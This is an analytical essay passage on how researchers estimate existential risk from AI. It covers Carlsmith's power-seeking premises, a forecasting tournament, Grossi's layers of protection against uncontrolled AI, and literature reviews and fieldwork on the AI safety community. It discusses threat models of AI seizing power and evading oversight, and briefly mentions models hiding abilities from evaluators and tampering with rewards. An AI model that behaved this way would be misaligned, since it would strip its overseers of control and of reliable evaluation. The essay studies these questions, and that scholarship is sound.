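*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (2020), by SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox, reviews ways of estimating the probability of disasters that have never happened, from simple models and fault trees to opinion surveys and prediction markets. Beard, Rowe and Fox compared the methods' rigour, their treatment of uncertainty, how easily researchers with little money could use them, and how useful the results were for policy. They found no method that was best for every purpose. More damagingly,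 they found that people in the field often kept citing figures from poor applications of a method when better applications existed. Their answer to Stirling on the uncertainty cell is that some ways of estimating are better than others even when there are no past cases to count.

One common method is to break a catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) does this for the fear that AI systems will take control from people. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at Open Philanthropy, set out six premises about the world by 2070. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming all the earlier ones were true, so the estimates can be multiplied to give the probability that all six are true. The table gives his figures and shows how the result changes if each moves by ten percentage points.

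| Premise | Carlsmith | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would do for them | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
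| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| **All six together** | **5.1%** | **1.6%** | **12.7%** |

The highest total is nearly eight times the lowest, although few people could say with confidence whether a premise like the third has a 30%, 40% or 50% chance of being true. A ten-point change affects the total more when the estimate is smaller. Lowering a 40% premise to 30% reduces the total by a quarter, while lowering the last premise from 95% to 85% reduces it by about a tenth.

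Carlsmith was open about this. When he tested low and high inputs, the totals ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his central estimate to more than 10%. A reader who now considers the first two premises certain and keeps his probabilities for the other four would get 9.9%.

Carlsmith also discusses ways the method could mislead. People rarely feel sure enough to give any premise 99%, so an argument with more steps tends to produce a lower overall probability. They may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true when judging later ones. But an AI catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, which makes the estimate a lower bound. Most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

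In Stirling's table, the first five of Carlsmith's six premises fall mostly under uncertainty, but the last falls largely under ambiguity. Someone who thought that AI systems would run the world well, and did not mind who was in charge, could accept Carlsmith's first five figures, put the last near zero, and conclude that there was almost no risk of this kind. Further research on how AI systems behave might not change that person's mind.

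In other respects, Carlsmith comes close to following Stirling's recommendation that advice be "plural and conditional", meaning that experts should set out several reasonable interpretations and the assumptions behind each. Carlsmith states his assumptions and invites readers to substitute their own numbers. The problem arises when other people quote his result as a single number. Hadshar's comparison, for instance, lists Carlsmith's estimate as 5%, next to a dozen other single figures.

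### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Asking more people is an obvious way to reduce the influence of one person's moods and friends on an estimate. From June to October 2022, 169 people predicted threats to humanity in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Roughly half were specialists in AI, nuclear war, disease or existential risk in general. The others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events over a year or two, mostly in politics and economics.

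The participants first made their forecasts alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, after which the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of debate. Participants had to write down their reasons, and the organisers gave prizes for persuasive ones. This took far more effort than answering a questionnaire such as AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers.

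Experts and superforecasters still disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The gap was widest for AI. Hadshar reports that the median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 3% among the 29 AI experts who answered and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters.

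The superforecasters and the experts disagreed mostly about what powerful AI would do, rather than when it would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who replied raised their median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high.

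Four months of argument hardly changed the forecasters' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the forecasters had weighed the evidence impartially. They think people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no event will soon show they were wrong. In support, they found that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. The same people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

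The composition of the groups may explain part of the gap. Readers of the institute's announcement noted that, according to the full report, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts' median is therefore the view of the minority of specialists who chose to join such a contest and finished it.

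The organisers also needed a way to reward good forecasts about 2100 before then. They asked participants to predict one another's answers and gave higher scores to those who came closest. Hadshar says that people who do well at this also tend to be accurate about the near future, but nobody knows whether that holds over decades, and the method rewards people for sharing a mistake if everybody else makes it too. People with high scores gave lower probabilities of extinction. This supports the sceptics less than it appears to, because the superforecasters scored higher only by being good at predicting one another, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social circle who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts. To an STS scholar, this is a clear example of an epistemic culture, since the scores partly measured how well members of a community knew its opinions.

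The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. The organisers asked a separate sample of college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median answer was 5%. They later showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer fell to 1 in 15 million. Experts who had already thought about extinction are probably less suggestible, but the experiment did not include them.

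By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found the superforecasters and the experts about equally accurate overall. Both groups had overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

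These results remove one reason for preferring the superforecasters' low figures, which was that their record would make them better judges of AI. They do not show that the experts' fears are justified, because a person can be right about the speed of progress and wrong about the danger. The institute found almost no relationship between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about extinction. Individual forecasters also did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change. The next large set of answers is due in 2030.

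The tournament dealt with ambiguity by defining extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left, which avoided the dispute about what kind of future would be a catastrophe. It was also a serious attempt to reduce uncertainty, but the two groups' medians still differed by nearly a factor of eight, and individual forecasts within each group varied by many orders of magnitude. A reader who has only the medians has the kind of information that Stirling complains about. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* calls the tournament's forecasts the gold standard for estimating future biological catastrophes, but admits that they may be wrong and that the two groups disagree substantially.

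### When the argument itself may be wrong

An estimate can also mislead because the reasoning behind it contains a mistake. Existential-risk researchers made this criticism themselves and expressed it mathematically. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the chance of catastrophe given that the report's argument is sound, and the chance that an argument has a hidden flaw is usually much greater than one in a billion.

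Let *X* mean that the catastrophe happens and *A* mean that the argument is sound. The catastrophe must happen either with the argument sound or with it unsound, and never both, so we can add the two probabilities:

P(*X*) = P(*X* and *A*) + P(*X* and not *A*)

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one of them multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Hence:

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*)

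The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose that the report's figure is one in a billion, that there is a 0.1% chance of a flaw in the argument, and that if there is a flaw, the chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000. Then:

P(*X*) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.0001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0000001

The total is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. For a disaster that would kill all eight billion people, this raises the expected number of deaths from 8 to about 800. Ord and colleagues use a more pessimistic example, in which the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if the argument fails, and get just over one in a million.

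A 0.1% chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all examined them as closely as the leading journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where an arithmetic error can kill, staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in roughly 11% of the statistical results.

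Ord and colleagues treat the probability that an argument is sound, P(*A*), as the product of three probabilities: that its general theory is adequate, that the model applying the theory to the case is adequate given the theory, and that the calculations are correct. If each is 99%, the argument has a 97% chance of being sound. Adding a second, independent argument considerably reduces the chance of error, because both would have to fail.

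Stirling uses nuclear power as a warning against probabilities. He says regulators' models implied that a given reactor would have a large release of radioactivity less than once in a million years. He counts one meltdown at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, and calculates that the actual rate has been worse than once in 4,000 reactor-years, or 250 times the modelled rate. His count is a little harsh, since a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. Treating them as one accident halves the rate, which would still be more than a hundred times the modelled one. Stirling still needed another probability, based on the record, to show how bad the models were.

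It is tempting to use the formula to support every warning of catastrophe, but its effect depends on the starting figure. Since P(*A*) is 1 − P(not *A*), we can rearrange it to isolate the correction:

P(*X*) − P(*X*|*A*) = P(not *A*) × [P(*X*|not *A*) − P(*X*|*A*)]

Correcting for a possible flaw in the argument raises the estimated probability of catastrophe only if catastrophe is more likely when the argument fails than when it succeeds. That is almost certainly true when the original estimate is one in a billion, because the probability could hardly be lower. When the original estimate is 10%, it may or may not be true. But if the chance of a flaw is only 0.1%, the correction to that 10% makes little difference, because the total must lie between 9.99% and 10.09%.

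However, a long argument about AI in the year 2070 has a much greater chance of being flawed. Suppose the argument puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and has a 30% chance of being flawed. If the risk is only 1% when the argument fails, the total risk falls to 7.3%. If it is 25%, perhaps because AI could cause a catastrophe in ways the argument left out, the total rises to 14.5%. People who dismiss the 10% estimate because the argument is speculative are therefore assuming that the risk is lower if the argument is wrong, which may be true but needs to be justified.

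The formula is the field's most direct reply to the problem of ignorance, since P(*X*|not *A*) is the chance of a disaster that the analysts' argument did not account for. Nobody has firm grounds for that number either. But the formula can show whether an estimate is too small to believe, given how often people make mistakes.

### Do decisions need a number anyway?

A common reply to Stirling is that people cannot avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. Carlsmith remarks that our actions often express "bets" about the future even when we make no forecast. Suppose a $1 billion safeguard would be certain to prevent a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. A government that wants to minimise its expected losses should buy the safeguard if the chance of the catastrophe is above one in 10,000. If it declines, it is acting as if the chance were lower, whether or not any official has thought about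 it.

Stirling could answer that a government need not minimise expected losses. He mentions other rules that require no probabilities, such as choosing whatever would cause the least regret. This rule favours buying the safeguard, because a government that buys it and never needs it will regret $1 billion, while one that declines and suffers the catastrophe will regret nearly $10 trillion. But the same reasoning would justify spending $1 billion on a defence against invaders from space, provided that it would work. To avoid this, officials have to decide which catastrophes are too far-fetched to consider, which is a rough judgement of probability.

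The reply therefore works for the uncertainty cell, although a decision shows only whether someone's estimate is above or below a threshold. It does not resolve ambiguity, because people must agree on what would count as a $10 trillion loss before they can do the calculation. It also does not help with ignorance, because nobody can price a safeguard against a danger nobody has imagined. For ignorance, Stirling recommends asking how easily a choice could be reversed. For example, a company can withdraw an AI model that runs only on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that anyone could download.

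Defenders of numbers also argue that words are worse. Carlsmith gave percentages because he thought phrases such as "significant risk" would make it harder for people to see where they disagreed. The tournament results support this. An expert who put the chance of extinction from AI at 3% and a superforecaster who put it at 0.38% could both have called it "unlikely but serious" and thought they agreed. This is another good reply about uncertainty, but numbers can make ambiguity worse, because two people who both say 5% may be thinking of different disasters. The best practice is to state the number and the outcome together, as the tournament did, and to give the assumptions.

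Huw Price, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre, thinks critics ask for too much precision. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. Managers had aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000 launches, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman later consulted thought the chance was about one in 100. No large trials existed to settle the matter, and the launch decision could not wait for them. Price concludes that AI differs from this case only in degree.

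The difference in degree is large, as Price partly concedes. The *Challenger* engineers had designed the seals and were worried about a particular launch. Still, his conclusion requires much less than an exact probability. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on the risk from a technology that threatens the species. The superforecasters' 0.38% is 38,000 times as high. Even if their estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would exceed Price's limit, and he would still want governments to pay attention.

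Under this principle, anybody could demand attention by describing a large enough disaster, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are "very far from tiny". That is true, but the reply relies on the estimates that critics such as Stirling distrust, so it will not persuade someone who thinks those estimates have no basis.

A result from the tournament supports Price's argument better. When the organisers asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI, even though their estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of eight. If the same is true of governments, the case for more research on AI risk does not depend on whether Carlsmith's answer should have been 2% or 12%. The case for drastic action might depend on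 it, because drastic measures can themselves be dangerous, as Cremer and Kemp argue. Price's principle applies to those dangers as well.

His argument therefore addresses uncertainty, and does so well when the proposed response is inexpensive. It doesn't resolve ambiguity, because people who disagree about which futures would be disasters will also disagree about how large the catastrophe would be.

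Ignorance is the hardest case to address. Critics sometimes suggest that when we know so little, we should assume that the risk is low. Marco Grossi's *What are the odds?* (2025) gives reasons to doubt this, but his arguments do not favour high numbers either. Grossi examines a model by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, in which humanity has four layers of protection. AI may never become extremely powerful; people may ban the research; powerful systems may have harmless goals; or people may be able to detect and disable the dangerous ones. Disaster requires all four layers to fail. If we know nothing and give each layer a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of disaster is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%.

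Grossi points out that the layers depend on one another. People would probably use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, which works only if the overseers have acceptable goals. If the layer of harmless goals fails, much of the oversight fails too. He therefore raises the chance that oversight fails from 50% to 75%, which brings the total to 9.4%. Adding a link between oversight and a ban on research brings it to 10.4%. These figures depend on giving equal chances to possibilities we know nothing about, a principle Grossi admits is controversial. Even so, they show that a person who is completely undecided about every layer can still have reason to raise the total.

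He then considers layers of protection that nobody has thought of. One more, with the same 50% chance of failing, would cut the original 6.25% to 3.1%. Four more would cut it to 0.39%. We cannot tell from present knowledge how many to include, and the unknown layers might depend on the known ones in unknown ways. Trying to use one layer can also weaken another. If governments cut off money for AI research and somebody built a very powerful system anyway, people might face it with outdated methods of control.

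Grossi concludes that we probably cannot give the chance of disaster a number, or even a range, unless we assume that our list of protections is right. This is close to Stirling's own view, and it is awkward for citizens who want to hold AI to a limit of one in a million. On Grossi's starting assumptions, the four known protections leave a risk more than 60,000 times the limit, and adding sixteen unknown ones would bring it just under. Advisers can tell the citizens what follows from a given list of protections, but they cannot count the ones missing from it.

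## What reviews of the research literature show

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) review peer-reviewed publications about AI escaping human control and note what they never discuss. They draw on STS and on technology assessment, a neighbouring field whose practitioners advise governments about new technologies. They conclude that the futures in these publications are "wishful worries" rather than plausible dangers that policymakers must prioritise.

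### Eighty-one papers on AI out of control

On 27 September 2024, Bareis and colleagues searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, for publications that mentioned AI together with "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "human extinction", or that used phrases such as "rogue AI". The search produced 233 records, including 45 duplicates. The team excluded 78 papers after reading the abstracts and another 29 after reading the full articles, because they were not mainly about existential risk and AI's role in it or failed the other criteria. At least two of the three researchers read each of the 81 papers that remained.

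They asked how the papers define AI, connect it with existential risk, and treat time and probability, and which material, institutional and economic conditions the papers discuss.

Many of the papers define AI by comparing it with people. They cite the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, or victories at chess and Go. Bareis and colleagues object that success in a closed game with fixed rules is poor evidence of general ability. A large share of the papers also associate dangerous AI with consciousness, self-awareness or moral feeling. One author expects AI to develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality. According to Bareis and colleagues, such authors tend to assume, without explaining how, that machines will acquire these mental states, and they slide from discussing AI to AGI, which they seldom define.

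The criticism of those papers is fair, but the main arguments for AI risk do not depend on consciousness. None of Carlsmith's six premises requires it. Even within the sample, the philosopher Leonard Dung describes the dangerous systems as ones that surpass people at tasks such as planning, persuasion and hacking.

Bareis and colleagues also found that calculated probabilities, thresholds and dates were very common. Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Two other philosophers, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, suggest that building AI agents out of language models could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make their authors look like impartial experts. They also think the figures implicitly prescribe action, because if a measure would reduce the risk of extinction by some percentage,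 it seems that somebody ought to adopt it. They similarly criticize papers in which AGI arrives suddenly, since this implies that people have only a brief chance to act.

Bareis and colleagues' most important finding is that almost none of the papers discusses the chips, training data, server farms, investment or politics on which AI depends. AI appears instead as an independent agent whose abilities simply grow. They found a few exceptions. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that physical limits on chips and falling research productivity would slow any runaway growth in machine intelligence. Leggett compares uncontrolled AI to the corporate economy, which already manipulates people in pursuit of a single goal, a return on capital.

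Human-IST (2026), a research institute at the University of Fribourg, where Bareis works, summarised this as a "complete lack of interdisciplinarity" in the sample. That is an exaggeration, because the sample includes a study of AI apocalypticism by the anthropologist Beth Singler. The paper is more careful, but it describes its results with words such as "many" and "few" instead of counts, so a reader cannot tell whether consciousness matters in 15 of the 81 papers or in 40. The list of papers is public, so another team could produce the counts.

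### Does the sample represent the field?

Bareis and colleagues chose the two databases because they expected strict inclusion standards to select well-argued papers. If even these papers were speculative, there would be little reason to expect better from blogs and popular books. This test suits AI safety less well than medicine, because AI safety researchers often don't publish their most important results in journals. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had to collect preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, because AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own and its latest work often appears in preprints and blog posts. Ahmed and colleagues' study of the community had also reported this reliance on preprints and blog posts.

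Such a search can miss work like Carlsmith's analysis, which he wrote as a report for a foundation. One of his six premises is about the incentives to build dangerous systems, the kind of social condition that Bareis and colleagues found missing. Company documents such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are also outside the databases.

The search terms narrowed the sample further because they did not include "AI safety" or "alignment", the usual word for making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. For example, the search would miss an experimental paper on whether a model hides its abilities from evaluators unless the paper mentioned extinction, catastrophic risk or rogue AI. Even then, the team would discard it if extinction was not its main subject. The method therefore favours people who argue about catastrophe in general over people who run experiments to prevent it.

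The sample includes papers by Yudkowsky and by Stuart Armstrong, one of the first AI safety researchers at Oxford, so it is not limited to eccentrics. It is a reasonable guide to indexed publications on whether AI might end humanity, but a poor guide to AI safety as a whole, because many of the people being criticised publish outside the two databases. Bareis and colleagues concede part of this, noting that critics of the field also seem to publish elsewhere.

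### Who brought extinction into politics?

Bareis and colleagues offer good evidence that the fear of extinction has influenced politics. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the one-sentence warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. The Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco organisation that published the warning, helped draft a California bill that would have required safety tests for advanced models. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

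They add that close ties between investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen and US vice president JD Vance helped move the extinction agenda "into the center of US policymaking". The three men's public statements are mostly evidence against this claim. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error. That October, his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* listed "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign to demoralise society about technology. Vance told an international summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. That May, he said he had read the scenario *AI 2027* but doubted that the United States could safely pause if China did not.

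Thiel contributed to the movement by helping to fund Yudkowsky's institute in its early years. By 2025, however, he was warning that fear of such catastrophes could help a tyrannical world government gain power. The claim is therefore out of date about Thiel, and it is wrong about Andreessen and Vance.

The mistake is in the paper's introduction and does not affect its reading of the 81 papers, but it weakens the later argument that powerful companies promote the story of uncontrollable AI to increase their own value. Some companies may do so, but Andreessen's firm invests heavily in AI and he has campaigned against the story. A scholar who followed the symmetry principle would look for the interests behind both his dismissal of the risk and other people's warnings.

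### The same databases, a different field

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) used the same two databases and found almost the opposite kind of literature. On 1 November 2023, they searched titles, abstracts and keywords for AI or machine learning together with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed references to and from 11 influential papers to catch work the databases lacked. The databases yielded 2,666 papers and the references another 117. They excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

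They sorted these into eight types of risk. The most common, with 110 papers, was "noise and outliers", meaning errors that occur when data are mislabelled, corrupted or unusual. The least common, with 20, was "undesirable behavior", which includes machines that tamper with their own reward signals and the few papers directly about existential risk. Kasirzadeh (2025) later reported in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that about two-thirds of the 383 papers proposed or tested concrete techniques. Overall, the papers seem to be mostly about making unreliable software more reliable, and hardly any concern conscious machines.

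Each team largely found what its search terms described. A search for "human extinction" returns speculation about the end of humanity, and a search for "robust" returns methods for training a classifier when some of the labels are wrong. It is debatable whether the classifier work belongs to AI safety. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe, there is no consensus on what makes a topic part of AI safety, so a team has to decide what to include before it can count anything. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's result is good evidence that researchers publish a lot of safety work that has nothing to do with extinction. It is weaker evidence about people who call themselves AI safety researchers, because many of them discuss their ideas in online forums, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh admit they left out.

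Counting papers by topic also shows little about why researchers wrote them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's examples include a well-known paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback. One researcher might do such work because they fear that a future system will escape control, and another because customers want a chatbot that follows instructions, but their papers could look almost identical. People who worry about extinction have therefore probably written more papers than the small number that mention it.

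Kasirzadeh argues that extinction from superintelligent AI should be neither the only basis for AI policy nor the most urgent one. The 383 papers cannot establish this, because the number of papers on a danger does not show how large it is. Her better argument, which does not depend on the count, is that people can agree that self-driving cars should obey speed limits even if they never agree on the probability of extinction, and that the inspectors and incident reports required for ordinary failures might also help with worse ones. She compares this with aviation, where inspections became strict over decades as people learned from crashes. The comparison is weaker for extinction, because nobody would survive to learn from it.

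### How far AI safety and AI ethics engage each other

For their 2026 study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers published up to July 2025. The ethics half contains all 1,775 papers from two conferences since they began in 2018, one on AI, ethics and society and the other on fairness, accountability and transparency. The safety half contains 1,780 papers from the earlier collection and from the 35 laboratories and researchers, so it covers much of the work that Bareis and colleagues missed.

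A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and scored it from one to four on how seriously it discusses the other field and on how far it combines the two fields' ideas. The two scores placed each paper in one of four groups, except for 19 papers whose full text was unavailable.

| Group | Discusses the other field | Combines the two fields' ideas | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | No | No | 3,373 (95.4%) |
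| Compartmentalised coexistence | No | Yes | 72 (2.0%) |
| Critical bridging | Yes | Yes | 59 (1.7%) |
| Radical confrontation | Yes | No | 32 (0.9%) |

Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mention the other field. The remaining disengaged papers mention it only in passing. Open attacks are very rare, but they are more common in ethics papers than in safety papers. Safety papers are more likely to belong to the coexistence and bridging groups.

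Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage with the disagreements between the fields, but their scores measure only omission. Leaving racial bias out of a paper on mislabelled photographs is not in itself a refusal to discuss it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also excluded self-described "sociotechnical AI safety" work, the approach Lazar and Nelson recommend, where one would expect to find people bridging the fields. The 95.4% figure shows that most papers keep to their own subject, which is normal in science, but it cannot show how many should have drawn on the other field.

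A study of co-authorship supports the finding of separation between safety and ethics research. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped the collaborations among the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of the selected papers. By their measure, 83.1% of the collaborations were within one field. A chain of at most five collaborations connected 16.9% of the pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" to the same authors at random.

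Roytburg and Miller also report that the links between the fields depend on a handful of people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence comes from how AI researchers collaborate in general, with a few very prolific authors at the centre, rather than from the division between safety and ethics. Individual researchers are also less divided than their collaborations suggest. About half of those with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields, though a single keyword was enough to count.

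Neither study can show that the two groups fail to read each other, because people often learn from work they neither cite nor collaborate on. The comparison of subjects is more informative. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields study how to explain what a model is doing, how benchmarks can mislead and what is wrong with current governance. But some methods belong almost entirely to one field. Ethics researchers frequently involve the people a system affects in designing or judging it, while safety researchers almost never do. Jasanoff's questions about vulnerability would lead one to expect this omission. Ethics researchers have not taken up monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

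### Would the missing factors change an estimate?

These reviews can show which topics researchers discuss, which disciplines they draw on and what they leave out, but none tests whether adding an omitted factor to a risk assessment would change the result.

The answer is hard to guess because changes to Carlsmith's figures can offset each other. If a shortage of chips lowered the probability that people can afford to build the dangerous systems by 2070 from 65% to 55%, his total would fall from 5.1% to 4.3%. If competition between companies made careless use more common, and raised the probability that some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage from 65% to 75%, that change alone would raise the total to 5.9%. With both changes, the total would be 5.0%, close to the original 5.1%.

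Bareis and colleagues emphasise conditions that would slow AI down, such as scarce chips and Thorstad's limits on growth. These could well lower an estimate of the risk, and ignoring them would be a mistake whatever the forecaster's values. But the conditions also include rivalry between states and a few firms' control of the infrastructure, which could raise the estimate. Concentrated infrastructure could also lower it, since a government can inspect ten large data centres more easily than a thousand small ones, though a hostile system or person would need to seize only ten. If an estimate omits these conditions, that is a good reason to distrust its precision, but it does not show that the estimate is too high.

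For the same reason, the weakness of many of the 81 papers does not show that the danger is implausible. Bareis and colleagues themselves say that nobody can prove or disprove these futures. Bad arguments for a conclusion give no reason to believe it, but the better arguments still need answers. Thorstad tries to answer one of the better arguments, which makes his paper more useful to a forecaster than a count of how many others overlooked the same point.

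Bareis and colleagues also recommend shifting attention from the worst possible outcomes to how people build and use AI now. Whether that is good advice depends partly on how much weight a person gives to present and future harms, and partly on whether worrying about extinction distracts people from present harms, which researchers can test by experiment. A review of publications cannot settle either question, and it usually cannot show why an author left something out. An author who never mentions chips may have decided that they make no difference by 2100, or may never have thought about them.

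## What fieldwork and interviews show about the AI safety community

Finding out why researchers leave something out requires watching them work or asking them. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina watched physicists and biologists work, and her idea of an "epistemic culture" refers to the shared ways researchers in a field decide what they know. A team at Princeton later used this idea to describe AI safety.

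### Two sciences and two kinds of evidence

Knorr Cetina's *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation* compares particle physics at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, with molecular biology, and argues that the two sciences treat evidence quite differently. Textbooks, by contrast, tend to present one experimental method for all of science.

Molecular biologists can handle their material directly. If a procedure fails, they often vary it until some version works, without first finding out what went wrong. Knorr Cetina calls this "blind variation and selection by success". The physicists were looking for particles that were too small to see and mostly vanished within a billionth of a second. In their search for the Z particle in the early 1980s, they kept fewer than one event in ten billion. They spent more time building and studying their detector than on data. They did not accept a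 measurement as a result until they had combined it with theory and simulations. They often published a limit, a mass below which a particle they had failed to find was unlikely to exist.

Neither group is less scientific than the other, so saying that AI safety has an epistemic culture does not imply that it is unscientific. The important questions are what its members accept as evidence and whether an outsider could check it.

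### How Ahmed and colleagues studied AI safety

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They analyse four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

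In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said the team began in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, and looked at who did AI safety work. They also studied the career site 80,000 Hours and research posted on forums. Ahmed had been meeting members of the community since she was a graduate student at Berkeley. According to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), the team's research on the working practices of alignment researchers was a separate project. The paper therefore mostly describes what the community does in public, which is a different kind of evidence from Knorr Cetina's observations in laboratories. Starting from one donor's grants was a sensible way to trace funding, but it favours people close to effective altruism and would probably miss, for example, an engineer who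 tests the brakes of self-driving cars.

**Forums and career advice.** 80,000 Hours recommends problems to work on according to their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Effective altruists often write this as a product:

good per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

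The first term depends partly on a moral conviction, because solving 1% of the problem does far more good if trillions of future people count. The last term is purely factual. An extra $1 million increases the resources of a $10 million field by 10%, but those of a $100 million field by only 1%. Ahmed points out that 80,000 Hours called AI safety neglected and that funding has since grown greatly. The site's own formula implies that a tenfold increase in funding makes an extra dollar a tenth as valuable, unless the other terms have risen. A committed longtermist should accept that criticism, though rapid progress in AI could well have raised the other terms.

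Ahmed also describes forum writers building very quickly on one another's unreviewed posts. But the forums do have standards. *The Seeker's Game*, a set of vignettes based on interviews in the San Francisco Bay Area, describes a writer, Adrian, who thinks in parables and streams of consciousness. Before posting on LessWrong, the main forum, he adds citations and explicit arguments because he expects readers to dismiss the post without them. The finished post doesn't show how he reached his conclusion. Scientists also tidy up messy experiments when they write papers, but their readers can at least repeat the experiments.

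Ahmed says the community has created its own polling organisations, which supply percentages to journalists and politicians. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15%, assuming that people develop AGI by 2070. Like Bostrom's definition of existential risk, this figure covers a drastic loss of humanity's "future potential" as well as extinction, so it combines a forecast with a value judgement.

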